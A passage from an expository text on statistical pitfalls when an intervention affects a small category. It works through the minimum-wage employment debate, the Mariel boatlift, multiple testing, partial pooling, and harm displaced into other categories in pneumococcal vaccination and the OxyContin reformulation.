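Other economists had found losses in total employment. According to Cengiz and colleagues, the baseline estimate of Meer and West (2016) was an *elasticity* of −0.074, meaning that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces total employment by 0.74%. Total employment is worth measuring because a higher minimum may slow job creation or close whole businesses, and a count of jobs near the minimum could miss some of those losses.

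Cengiz and colleagues examined a common method of this kind. It relates employment in each state to the level of the minimum wage over several decades, after allowing for permanent differences between states and for national changes in each year. In their data, it gave an employment elasticity of −0.137, so an average minimum wage increase of 10.1% would eliminate about 1.4% of all jobs. If all the lost jobs had paid less than the new minimum, about 16% of jobs below that level would have disappeared.

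They then repeated the analysis for each dollar of the wage scale. Almost the entire loss came from jobs that paid more than $15 an hour, though the minimum wages were mostly around $8 to $9. It also came only from workers whose age, education and other characteristics made them unlikely to earn the minimum. Workers with a medium or high probability of earning it showed no loss.

Cengiz and colleagues consider it implausible that a minimum wage of $9 destroys mostly jobs at or above the median wage. Minimum-wage workers account for only about 2% of production. Standard economic models imply that raising the minimum should barely affect the number of better-paid jobs and, if anything, slightly increase it. More likely, the boom of the 1980s and the recession of 1990–91 were sharper in states that happened to raise their minimum wages after 2000, and part of this earlier difference appeared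 in the long-run estimate as an effect of the later increases. When they restricted the long-run method to 1993–2016, which includes 86% of the increases, it too showed only small employment effects.

The same shock would have done much less damage to a study of a policy that affected half of all jobs. When a policy affects only 8.6% of jobs, even a slight divergence among the other 91.4% can exceed any realistic effect on the target.

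### The case for counting every job

In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) dispute the conclusion that employment held steady. They analysed the same 138 increases with a version of the design that Cengiz and colleagues had used as a robustness check, in which each increase has its own set of comparison states. They objected to two choices.

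One is the use of jobs per head of population. This ratio may not change if jobs and population both fall after a minimum wage increase, so Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez divided by a fixed population for each state. The other is the assumption that a minimum wage affects no jobs outside the range from $4 below it to $5 above it. They counted jobs at every wage, and also ran the analysis with states weighted equally instead of by population. The figures below are changes as a percentage of total employment.

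| Jobs by wage | Changing population, large states count more | Fixed population, large states count more | Fixed population, states count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $4 below the new minimum | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Up to $4 below it | −1.69 | −1.85 | −1.54 |
| From the minimum to $5 above it | +1.66 | +1.61 | +1.19 |
| $5 or more above it | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.84 |
| All jobs | −0.13 | −0.61 | −1.32 |

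With a fixed population, the fall in total employment is statistically significant under both weightings. But when states count equally, nearly two-thirds of the loss is in jobs that pay at least $5 above the minimum. By Cengiz and colleagues' reasoning, this is a sign that something else was happening in those states. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez interpret it as an effect of the minimum wage, because a restaurant that closes also lays off its manager. The wage data alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

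The timing of the losses could help show whether the minimum wage increases caused them, since a fall that began before an increase is unlikely to be its result. Total employment fell in the year before the increases. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez attribute this to states that raised their minimum several times in quick succession, so that the years before one increase were also the years after another. When they kept only increases at least five years apart in the same state, the earlier fall disappeared and the estimated losses grew to 0.9% or 1.5%, depending on the weighting. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) reports economist Jonathan Roth's suggestion that the problem may be larger than it appears in the paper's charts.

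Whether to hold population fixed depends on why people left. City Journal notes that if residents moved away because the minimum wage eliminated their jobs, dividing by the current population hides part of the effect. If they left because of high housing costs, holding population fixed attributes the effects of a separate problem to the minimum wage. Standardisation raises a similar difficulty, because adjusting for a change is right only if the intervention did not cause it.

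The critics have stronger evidence from restaurants, where the minimum wage affects a much larger share of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez estimate that restaurant employment fell by an average of 0.9% to 2.5% over the five years after an increase, depending on the analysis. All the estimates are statistically significant, even those that divide by the changing population, and none relies on job losses among well-paid workers in other industries. They conflict with Cengiz and colleagues, who found employment effects close to zero in industries that mainly serve local customers, such as restaurants and retail. In an earlier paper, *What's Across the Border?*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2023) also challenged a well-known study that compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state line and found no effect on restaurant jobs. They report that this result no longer holds when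 the comparison is between the two sides of commuting zones that cross state lines.

Studying restaurants also makes the effect on wages visible. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found a clear rise in average restaurant earnings but essentially no change in average earnings across the whole economy. Economists often divide the employment effect by the wage effect to see how many jobs are lost for a given pay rise. For the whole economy, this means dividing by a number close to zero, and one of the resulting ratios is −649, with a standard error of about 85,000.

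### Comparing places with different shares

Some countries have only a national minimum wage, so researchers there can't compare states that raised it with states that didn't. Instead, they often compare regions by the *fraction affected*, the share of workers who earned less than the new minimum before it took effect. If employment fell more in low-wage regions, where the new minimum affects more workers, they attribute the extra fall to the policy.

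If the outcome falls by τ inside the category and by δ outside it, the pooled fall in a region with category share s is sτ + (1 − s)δ = δ + s(τ − δ). Plotting this against s for many regions gives a straight line with slope τ − δ. If τ is 10 points and δ is 0.1 points, the slope is 9.9 points, which understates τ by 0.1 points. Back-scaling a single region with a 1% share would overstate τ by 9.9 points. Comparing regions avoids the large multiplier as long as the category effect is the same in every region and unrelated changes do not vary with the category share.

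Haanwinckel (2025), in *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?*, shows that these conditions can easily fail. He simulated economies in which the true effect was known and only the minimum wage changed. In one, the policy raised the employment rate by 1 percentage point, but the fraction-affected method estimated a rise of only 0.2 points. In another, the policy lowered the rate by 0.2 points, but the method estimated a fall of 3.8. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the fraction affected, but in these economies a higher minimum could create jobs in some regions and destroy them in others.

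An unrelated change can bias the method even when it happens in every region at once. Suppose wages everywhere become slightly less spread out. Fewer potential jobs would then pay less than the minimum, and low-wage regions benefit most because the minimum was preventing more jobs there. Their employment recovers relative to other regions, which can hide job losses caused by the minimum wage. In Haanwinckel's simulations, reducing the spread of log wages from 0.54 to 0.51 meaningfully increased the bias.

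Haanwinckel also simulated 500 economies with a wide range of settings. He counted an employment estimate as biased if its error was at least half a percentage point and at least a quarter of the true effect. Where the true effect of the minimum wage on employment was positive, the fraction-affected estimate was too low in 82% of cases. Where the true effect was negative, the estimate was too low in 56% of cases and too high in 19%. These results show that moving from a pooled total to a comparison based on category shares does not guarantee a better answer, though they do not apply directly to Cengiz and colleagues, who had separate state laws to compare.

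### Checking a category the intervention cannot reach

Cengiz and colleagues' analysis of well-paid jobs is an example of a more general check, in which the researcher uses the same method to estimate the "effect" on a category that the intervention cannot have affected. If the estimate is not about zero, something else differed between the places or periods, and it may have affected the target category too.

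Dryers would have been a poor choice for that category in a study of the washing machine tariffs, because sellers raised the prices of both machines. The category also has to be exposed to the same outside shocks as the target. Steady employment in hospitals would be weak evidence that no shock had hit restaurants, because a recession affects restaurants far more. Finally, the intervention must not push harm into the category, because displaced harm would look the same as an unrelated shock in this check.

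Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. In the version of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez with a fixed population and more weight on large states, the change in jobs paying $5 or more above the minimum was −0.24% of total employment, with a standard error of 0.32%. The change is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.86% to +0.38%. Dividing by the 8.6% share of affected workers gives a range of −10% to +4%. An unrelated change within that range could easily be larger than the 2.8% employment effect that Cengiz and colleagues estimated.

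Haanwinckel tested a similar check in his simulations by discarding every economy in which the fraction-affected method found a rise in wages at the 90th percentile. This left 345 of the 500 economies, and large biases were still common. The check can also reject a sound design, because some economic models predict that a minimum wage affects pay well above the median, for instance when workers move to better-paying firms.

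A researcher can work out beforehand how precise the check has to be. To keep the bias from back-scaling below 1 point, the unrelated change in the remainder must be less than s/(1 − s) points, which is about 0.05 points at a category share of 5% and 0.01 points at a share of 1%. Few studies can measure the remainder that precisely, so for a small category it is usually better to collect data on the category itself.

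## Noise in small categories, and estimates that borrow from other categories

The target category may supply very few cases even when researchers collect data on it directly. If a category contains n units and each fails with probability p, the standard error of its observed failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the standard error takes four times as many units. If failure rates are similar throughout a general sample, the standard error for a category that makes up a share s of the sample is 1/√s times that of the whole sample. For a category that makes up 1% of the sample, it is ten times as large.

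The table shows what this means for a category in which 20% of units fail.

| Failures | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 12.6 points | 6% to 51% |
| 10 in 50 | 5.7 points | 11% to 33% |
| 20 in 100 | 4.0 points | 13% to 29% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 1.3 points | 18% to 23% |

These are *Wilson intervals*, which contain every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of it. The simpler method of taking the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors works badly in small samples. It gives −5% to 45% for 2 failures in 10, and an interval of zero width for no failures in 10. The Wilson interval for no failures in 10 runs from 0% to 28%, so that result is compatible with a true failure rate of more than one in four.

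An evaluation has to compare two failure rates, so the errors in both rates add uncertainty to the estimated change. If failures in a category fall from 5 out of 10 to 2 out of 10, the estimated fall is 30 percentage points with a standard error of 20 points, which is not statistically significant.

### Why the smallest groups come first and last

Suppose 1,000 categories all have a true failure rate of 20%, and half contain 10 units each while the other half contain 1,000 each. About one in nine of the small categories will have no failures, and about one in eight will have an observed rate of 40% or more. Nearly all the large ones will have observed rates between 16% and 24%. If the categories are ranked by observed rate, small ones will therefore appear at both ends, even though all 1,000 have the same true rate.

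*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) shows that the US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest both tend to have small populations. Both groups are also mostly rural, in the Midwest, South and West, and often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are unlikely to explain the low rates. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest. Rates in the small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the largest counties all have rates of about 5.

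Small schools also tend to appear at both extremes of rankings. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the top 50 and 18% of the bottom 50, so their share of the top 50 is not good evidence that small schools are better. Across all the schools, size had no apparent relation to fifth-grade scores, and in the eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better. In North Carolina, which paid schools for improving their scores, the smallest tenth of schools won the highest honours 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1% of the time, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005). The worst schools were also in the smallest tenth.

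This kind of mistake can be expensive. From the late 1990s, the Gates Foundation and other donors paid to split large American schools into smaller ones, partly because small schools were so common among the best performers. The foundation announced in 2005 that it was moving away from this approach. A list of the best performers could not support the policy without a matching list of the worst. Supporters of small schools also had other arguments, which Wainer does not examine.

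### The Mariel boatlift

A long dispute in labour economics shows how hard it can be to choose between a broad group that dilutes an effect and a narrow one that contains very few people. Between April and October 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for Florida, and many settled in Miami. Economists have used their sudden arrival to study whether immigration lowers existing workers' wages.

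*The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card, 1990) found that the immigrants increased Miami's labour force by 7% but had virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (Borjas, 2017) objected that Card had looked at too broad a group. About 60% of the immigrants had not finished high school, so they increased the number of workers in Miami by 8% but the number without a high school diploma by almost 20%. Card's less-skilled group also included workers whose education ended with high school. Miami's labour force had about as many of these workers as dropouts, so combining the two would roughly halve the measured size of any effect confined to dropouts.

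Borjas therefore studied non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a diploma, and found that their wages fell by 10% to 30%. In the working-paper version, Borjas reports that male dropouts' wages fell more in Miami from the late 1970s to the early 1980s than in any of the other 43 metropolitan areas in the data. The wages of Miami's high school graduates did not fall comparably.

The wage data come from the March round of the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households. Before 1990, each round included an average of only 19.5 men in Miami who met Borjas's criteria. Borjas warns that such small samples add a lot of random noise, and he combines at least three years of data for each estimate.

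Economists usually analyse the logarithm of wages, in which a fall of 0.1 is a fall of about 10%. If log wages among such men have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average for 18 men has a standard error of 0.14, so chance could easily move a single year's figure by 25%. Pooling years and comparing the 65 men in the 1977–79 data with the 47 in the 1984–86 data gives a standard error of about 0.115, which is still too large to detect a real fall of 10% reliably. But Borjas's estimate for 1984–86, compared with all the other cities, was a fall of 0.393. That is more than three times the standard error, so it would be hard to attribute all of the fall to sampling error.

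Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, propose a different explanation, that the kind of men in the sample changed. The following table uses figures that Borjas later published. Its years are those in which the men earned the wages, one year before each March survey.

| Year | Men in sample | Share who were black | Age-adjusted log wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 22 | 36.3% | −0.179 |
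| 1979 | 17 | 63.0% | −0.101 |
| 1980 | 18 | 66.3% | −0.226 |
| 1981 | 20 | 65.3% | −0.263 |
| 1982 | 27 | 67.3% | −0.325 |
| 1983 | 18 | 63.4% | −0.566 |
| 1984 | 16 | 91.0% | −0.609 |
| 1985 | 15 | 75.3% | −0.613 |

Black men in this group earned 0.487 less in log wages than the others. A higher black share lowers the average even if nobody's wage changes, which is the mix effect from the previous section. In the 2017 version of their paper, Clemens and Hunt calculate that the change in the sample could by itself produce a fall of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the year and the comparison cities. They suggest that political pressure over earlier undercounts had led the survey to reach more low-income black men, and that it also picked up poor immigrants from Haiti. In Card's broader group, the black share hardly changed, because it fell among men who had finished high school as it rose among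 those who had not.

The largest of these figures come from comparing the years with the lowest and highest black shares. Averaging over several years gives a smaller effect. The black share rose from about 46% in 1977–79 to about 74% in 1981–86. At a wage gap of 0.487, that rise implies a fall of 0.14 in the average log wage, which actually fell by 0.37. On this simple arithmetic, the change in the sample explains a little more than a third of the fall.

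In a 2019 reply, Borjas points out that the rise in the black share does not match the timing of the fall in wages. The share jumped in the March 1980 survey, a month before the boatlift began, and then stayed at about 65% until 1983, while the log wage fell from −0.101 to −0.566. Dropping all the data from before the jump changed his estimate of the fall only from 0.393 to 0.385. When he adjusted wages for race, assuming the same racial wage gap in every city and at every level of education, wages in Miami still fell by 0.29 compared with a weighted mix of similar cities.

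Clemens, writing for the Center for Global Development, had already answered the argument about timing. The 1979 sample contains nine black men and eight others, so the average will vary a lot from year to year whatever the cause, and only the comparison of whole periods matters. He also found that the result depends on how flexible the adjustment for race is. If the adjustment assumes the same racial wage gap everywhere, about a third of the effect disappears. If the gap can differ between cities, more than half disappears. If it can also differ by education level, no effect remains relative to Card's comparison cities, and the 5% to 8% fall that remains relative to Borjas's is not distinguishable from zero.

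If the boatlift itself widened the racial wage gap among Miami's dropouts, the most flexible adjustment removes part of the effect that economists want to measure. Borjas gives the example of a city where half the low-skilled workers are black, and immigration lowers the log wage of black workers from 0.80 to 0.45 and that of white workers from 1.00 to 0.95. The average falls by 0.20, but the flexible adjustment gives a fall of 0.05. Clemens accepts that the boatlift could have widened the gap but considers it unlikely. Looking at the other men separately cannot settle the question, because the survey included only about six of them per year after 1980.

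Larger samples support a smaller effect. In another part of the same survey, with about 41 men a year instead of 18, wages fell about 5% between 1979 and 1985 relative to Card's comparison cities and just over 10% relative to Borjas's. Peri and Yasenov (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, found no significant effect in a wider sample of non-Cuban dropouts. Borjas objects that their sample in an earlier draft included women, recent Hispanic immigrants and teenagers still at school, and that including these groups could hide a fall in the wages of the men he studied.

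Borjas was right to look at dropouts, because any effect on wages was most likely to appear there. But the data are too sparse to show whether his large estimate reflects the boatlift or a change in who answered the survey. Clemens acknowledges that they are also too sparse to show that the effect was zero.

### Categories chosen after seeing the data

Borjas chose dropouts for a reason that did not depend on their wages. Often, though, a category attracts attention only because its figures look unusual. Gawande (1999), in *Cancer Cluster Myth*, describes the town of McFarland, California, where a mother whose child had cancer learned of four other cases within a few blocks. Doctors then found more cases, and the town's childhood cancer rate was four times as high as expected. People suspected pesticides in the wells.

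Four times the expected rate might be far more than chance could produce in a town picked in advance. But among 5,000 towns where doctors would expect 2.5 cases each, chance alone would give one or two towns ten cases or more. Residents will notice the high counts in those towns, and reporters will write about them rather than the others.

Testing every category in a dataset can also produce false alarms. If an intervention has no effect on any of 44 categories, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 44 × 0.05 = 2.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

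The best-known demonstration is the ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, which assigned more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo. Over five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign, as a warning about subgroup analysis. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 11.1% died with aspirin and 10.2% with the placebo. Among everyone else, 9.0% died with aspirin and 12.1% with the placebo.

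Testing the difference between the two effects would not have exposed the error, because the difference is about three standard errors, which an ordinary test would call significant. But the investigators could choose any two of the twelve signs, and choosing the two where aspirin looked worst produces a difference of about two standard errors on average even if star signs are irrelevant. A test that allows for all 66 possible pairs requires a difference of about 3.4 standard errors, which Gemini and Libra do not reach.

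Selecting results by their significance exaggerates real effects, especially in small categories. Suppose an intervention cuts failures in a category from 20% to 10%, and a study has 50 units in each arm. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so only an estimated fall of at least 14 points is significant. The chance of getting a significant estimate is about 29%, and such estimates average about 18 points, nearly twice the true effect. With 196 units per arm, which gives 80% power, the average significant estimate is about 11 points.

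The simplest way to limit false alarms is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 44 tests, each result has to be significant at the 0.11% level, which means it must be about 3.25 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but keeping 80% power in each category takes more than twice as many units (419 per arm instead of 196 in the example).

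A less strict method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, tries to limit the proportion of false alarms among the reported results. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect. The researcher ranks the 44 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/44, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The researcher then finds the last p-value below its threshold and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. This method suits a search for categories to examine further, where a few false leads do little harm.

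No correction is necessary if a researcher names one category before collecting data and tests only that one. A dated record of the choice lets other people check. Lail and Markham (2026) did something similar in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a study of *judge models*, which are language models that grade other models' responses. They added a sentence of guidance to the judge's instructions for each of five categories of question, and fixed the wording before their first data collection so that they could not tune it to the results. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 12 points. In the smallest category, which had 159 questions, it fell from 34.0% to 32.1%. The margin of error on a single rate in that category is about 7 points, and Lail and Markham treat the fall as noise.

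### Partial pooling

A small category's own data are noisy, while the average over all categories is precise but may be wrong for this one. *Partial pooling*, also called shrinkage, takes a weighted mix of the two:

estimate = w × (the category's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average over all categories)

The best weight depends on two variances. A is the variance between categories, meaning how much their true values differ from one another. V is the sampling variance of the category's own estimate, which is its standard error squared. If the overall average is itself precise, the mix has an expected squared error of w²V + (1 − w)²A. The first term is the noise in the category's data, and the second is the error from treating the category as average. The sum is smallest when

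w = A/(A + V)

When a category has plenty of data, its sampling variance V is small and its estimate stays close to its own average. When it has little data, or when the categories hardly differ, the estimate moves most of the way to the overall average. Wainer lists an old version of this rule, Kelley's equation, among the equations that are dangerous to ignore.

Suppose failure rates average 20% and true rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so A is 25 squared points. The table shows the estimate for a category with an observed rate of 40%.

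| Units in the category | V | Weight on its own data | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 16 | 61% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 94% | 39% |

With 10 units, the category's own rate is typically off by about 12.6 points, the overall average by 5, and the mix of the two by 4.6. Partial pooling would also remove most of the small schools from the top and bottom of a ranking, since their extreme scores are mostly noise.

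Analysts have to estimate A from the data. The observed variance between the category estimates is roughly A plus the average V, so they can subtract the average V from it. If the result is negative, they usually set A to zero, and every category gets the overall average as its estimate.

Persson and colleagues use the same idea to correct a model whose predicted effects are systematically wrong for some groups. They measure the error in each group with a randomised experiment and subtract only part of it, subtracting less where the measurement is noisier. In small groups the measured error is mostly noise, so subtracting all of it can leave the groups further apart than before.

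It is also possible to calculate how large a category must be before its own data beat the overall average. Suppose the true effect in the category differs from the average effect by a gap g. Using the average then gives a squared error of g². With n units per arm and a failure rate of about p in both, the category's own estimate has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when

n = 2p(1 − p)/g²

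For a failure rate of 20% and a gap of 10 points, this is 0.32/0.01, or 32 units per arm. It falls to 8 for a gap of 20 points, and rises to 128 for 5 points and 800 for 2 points. An analyst who expects small differences between categories therefore needs a lot of data before separate estimates are worth having.

But beating the average is a low standard. With 32 units per arm, the category's estimate has a standard error of 10 points, so a study of that size would detect a 10-point effect only about one time in six.

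### The trap for targeted interventions

Partial pooling works well when an analyst has no reason to expect any one category to differ from the others. For example, the best estimate of aspirin's effect on people born under Gemini is close to its effect on everyone. But when an intervention is aimed at a single category, there is a strong reason to expect that category to differ. If the model does not include that information, shrinkage can remove nearly all of a real effect from the estimate.

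Suppose an evaluator measures failures in 44 categories before and after an intervention, using 10 items per category each time. Some safety benchmarks for language models have roughly this layout. The true failure rate starts at 50% in every category. The intervention lowers it to 20% in the target category and does not change it in the other 43. Suppose also that the measured fall in the target category equals the true fall of 30 points.

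1. The average fall over all 44 categories is 30/44, or about 0.7 points.
2. The variance between the true effects is 30² × (1/44) × (43/44), so A is about 20 in squared points. It is small because 43 of the 44 effects are identical.
3. The sampling variance of the change in the target category is 0.5 × 0.5/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.041, so V is 410 in squared points.
4. The weight on the category's own data is 20/(20 + 410), or about 4.7%.
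5. The partially pooled estimate is 0.7 + 0.047 × (30 − 0.7), or about 2 points.

The model reduces a 30-point fall to an estimated 2 points. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the analyst knows A. With so few items per category, the estimate of A would be zero or below more than 40% of the time. The estimated fall would then be the overall average, here 0.7 points.

The arithmetic is correct. Among the 43 unaffected categories, chance alone would produce a fall of 30 points or more in about six, so it is reasonable to dismiss most of a 30-point fall in an arbitrary category as noise. The model treats the target category the same way because it includes no information about which category the intervention targeted.

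Shrinkage cuts the total squared error across all 44 categories by about 96% compared with separate estimates. But about 94% of the remaining error is in the target category, the one the evaluator wanted to know about. A method that minimises average error can easily make the estimate for one category worse while improving the rest.

More data solves the problem only gradually. Having 36 items in the target category in each measurement is enough to detect a fall from 50% to 20% with 80% power, but ordinary shrinkage would still give an estimated fall of only about 5 points. The category would need about 205 items for its own data to get half the weight in the estimate.

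A model can also pool categories without the analyst choosing to. Many machine-learning models use *regularisation*, a penalty on complexity that pulls weakly supported differences towards zero. Persson and colleagues note that it can remove the variables the analyst included to identify each group, which limits the differences in effect that the model can detect.

### Naming the target in the model

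The analyst can fix this by specifying in the model which category the intervention targeted. The simplest way is to estimate the target category from its own data and apply partial pooling only to the other 43. In the example, the estimated fall is then the full 30 points, with a standard error of 20 because ten items provide little information.

The analyst can get the same result by adding an indicator that equals 1 for targeted categories and 0 for the others. Each category's estimate then shrinks towards the average for its own group. With a single target, that average is the target's own estimate, so it doesn't shrink. With five targets of 10 items each, all of which fall from 50% to 20%, the average fall has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 20 for a single target. The analyst can then detect an effect on the targets as a group, and borrow from the group to improve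 the estimate for each one. If the regularisation penalises the indicator, the targets' estimates are again pulled towards those of the untargeted categories.

Evidence from earlier interventions of the same kind can also help. If previous campaigns had lowered failures in their own targets by 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between campaigns, A would be 225 and the weight on the new data would be 225/(225 + 410), or 35%. The estimated fall would be 27 points, with a standard error of 12. This estimate is more precise if the earlier campaigns are a fair guide, but they would receive nearly two-thirds of the weight, so the evaluator should report the unpooled estimate next to it.

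The untargeted categories can still serve as a comparison group, as in a difference-in-differences design, if the intervention did not affect them. Subtracting their average change from the target category's change adds little noise, because the average over 43 categories has a standard error of only 3.4 points.

The analyst has to name the target before looking at the results. If someone labels whichever of the 44 categories fell most as the target, the model will leave a chance result unshrunk. Ordinary shrinkage is better for a category that stands out only in hindsight.

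## When the harm moves to another category

The dilution formula, pooled effect = sτ, leaves out any harm that the intervention moves into other categories. Including the effects on those categories gives

pooled effect = sτ + Σ sₖτₖ

where sₖ is the share of another category k, τₖ is the fall in its outcome rate that the intervention causes, and Σ means adding up all the other categories. If the intervention pushes harm into a category, τₖ is negative there. The *displaced fraction*, d, is the harm gained elsewhere divided by the harm removed from the target:

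d = −Σ sₖτₖ / (sτ)

The pooled effect is then sτ(1 − d). In the earlier example of 100,000 people, d is 0.6 if 60 of the 100 prevented events reappear elsewhere. When d is 1, the intervention has only moved the harm, and when d is greater than 1, it has increased the total harm. Benefits can also spread beyond the target category, which makes d negative. If d is −0.2, the total benefit is 20% larger than the benefit measured in the target category.

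Displacement is hard to detect when it is spread thinly. Suppose a trial compares two groups of 100,000 people, and only one gets the intervention. In that group, 60 extra events among the 98,000 people in the remainder raise the count from 980 to 1,040. If events occur independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum, or 45 here, so the rise is not significant. But if all 60 occur in one substitute category of 2,000 people, the count there rises from 20 to 80. The standard error is then 10, so the rise is six standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

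A substitute category also makes a very poor comparison group. In this example, the rate falls by 5 points in the target and rises by 3 points in the substitute. A difference-in-differences analysis would therefore produce an estimated benefit of 8 points, although the net reduction of 40 events equals only 2 points.

### Vaccines against some types of a bacterium

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, causes pneumonia and meningitis. It has more than 90 known types, called serotypes, and each vaccine covers only some of them. The UK added a vaccine against seven serotypes, PCV7, to its childhood programme in September 2006. *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts six years after introduction* reports that these seven had caused 74% of invasive disease among children under 2 in England and Wales. (Disease is invasive when the bacteria reach the blood or another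 normally sterile part of the body.) Within four years, invasive disease from the seven serotypes fell by 98% in children under 2 and by 81% in people aged 65 and over.

The older people had not received PCV7, but they benefited because vaccinated children became less likely to carry these serotypes in their noses and throats and pass them on. An evaluation confined to vaccinated children would have missed this benefit. However, *Trends in invasive and non-invasive Streptococcus pneumoniae disease in adults hospitalised* describes subsequent *serotype replacement*, in which other serotypes took the place of those in the vaccine as causes of disease.

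In April 2010, the UK switched to PCV13, which covers six more serotypes. *Pneumococcal serotype evolution in Western Europe* reports the rate of all invasive disease before and after the switch, and the share caused by serotypes in PCV13. Multiplying the two gives the rates below.

| UK cases per 100,000 people | 2008–10 | 2013–14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over: PCV13 serotypes | 14.9 | 4.3 | −71% |
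| Aged 65 and over: other serotypes | 12.7 | 16.3 | +28% |
| Aged 65 and over: all invasive disease | 27.6 | 20.6 | −25% |
| Under 2: PCV13 serotypes | 15.1 | 1.8 | −88% |
| Under 2: other serotypes | 7.1 | 10.2 | +44% |
| Under 2: all invasive disease | 22.2 | 12.0 | −46% |

Among older people, disease from PCV13 serotypes fell by 10.6 cases per 100,000 and disease from other serotypes rose by 3.6, which gives a displaced fraction of about 34%. The fraction for children under 2 is about 23%, a rougher estimate because the published serotype shares are for children under 5. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons, so they include the whole rise in other serotypes, whether or not vaccination caused it. The comparisons also start two to four years after PCV7 arrived, when some replacement had already happened.

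The displaced fraction depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the target. By 2008–10, serotypes 7F, 19A and 1 had become common causes of disease in young children. When PCV7 was the intervention, these cases counted as displacement. PCV13 covers all three serotypes, so these cases became part of the target, and they declined after the switch from PCV7 to PCV13.

The displaced fraction also depends on when the evaluator stops counting. *Serotype Distribution and Disease Severity in Adults Hospitalized with Streptococcus pneumoniae Infection* reports that disease from PCV13 serotypes in England levelled off at about 8 cases per 100,000 people, while disease from other serotypes rose in every age group. If the target has stopped improving and replacement continues, the displaced fraction grows. Some replacement can be sudden. Makwana, Ladhani and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Spread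 of Pneumococcal Nonvaccine Serotype 7C*, found that serotype 7C caused 29 cases in England and Wales in 2016–17, after averaging three a year since 2000. Almost all of the increase came from a strain previously associated with 19F, a serotype in both vaccines.

Forecasts of replacement based on one country's data have been unreliable in others. According to *Mathematical Modelling Long-Term Effects of Replacing Prevnar7 with Prevnar13*, a model based on American data predicted that PCV7 would produce a lasting fall in all invasive disease in England and Wales, with little replacement. After three years of local data, an updated model predicted that replacement would cancel most of the long-term benefit. *Impact of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on invasive pneumococcal disease in children*, a Czech study, cites research in which disease from non-vaccine serotypes increased at most of 21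 sites, but by very different amounts. A study of children under 15 in Madrid found no replacement after PCV13.

The total can fall by a smaller percentage than the target even when no replacement occurs. *State-of-the-art in the pneumococcal field* reports that among North American children under 5, disease from PCV13 serotypes fell by 87% and all invasive disease by 61%. If PCV13 serotypes had caused 70% of cases beforehand, dilution alone would explain the gap, since 0.87 × 0.70 is 0.61. If they had caused 90%, the total would have fallen by 78% without displacement, so the displaced fraction would be about 22%. To tell dilution from displacement, an analyst needs the event share or, preferably, a separate count of disease from the other serotypes.

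### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill could crush it to get the full dose at once. In August 2010, its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, the rate of deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

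Many other things changed in those years, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula's *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse from 2004 to 2009, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse of the old one had been most common.

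Before 2010, heroin deaths were neither higher nor growing faster in states with more OxyContin misuse. Afterwards, each additional percentage point of initial misuse was associated with a further 0.8-point fall in misuse and, by 2013, 2.5 more heroin deaths a year per 100,000 people. The increase tracked misuse of OxyContin rather than misuse of painkillers in general, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. These results are good evidence that the reformulation increased heroin deaths.

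Alpert and colleagues estimate that the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin accounts for up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. The figure is uncertain because it relies on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists.

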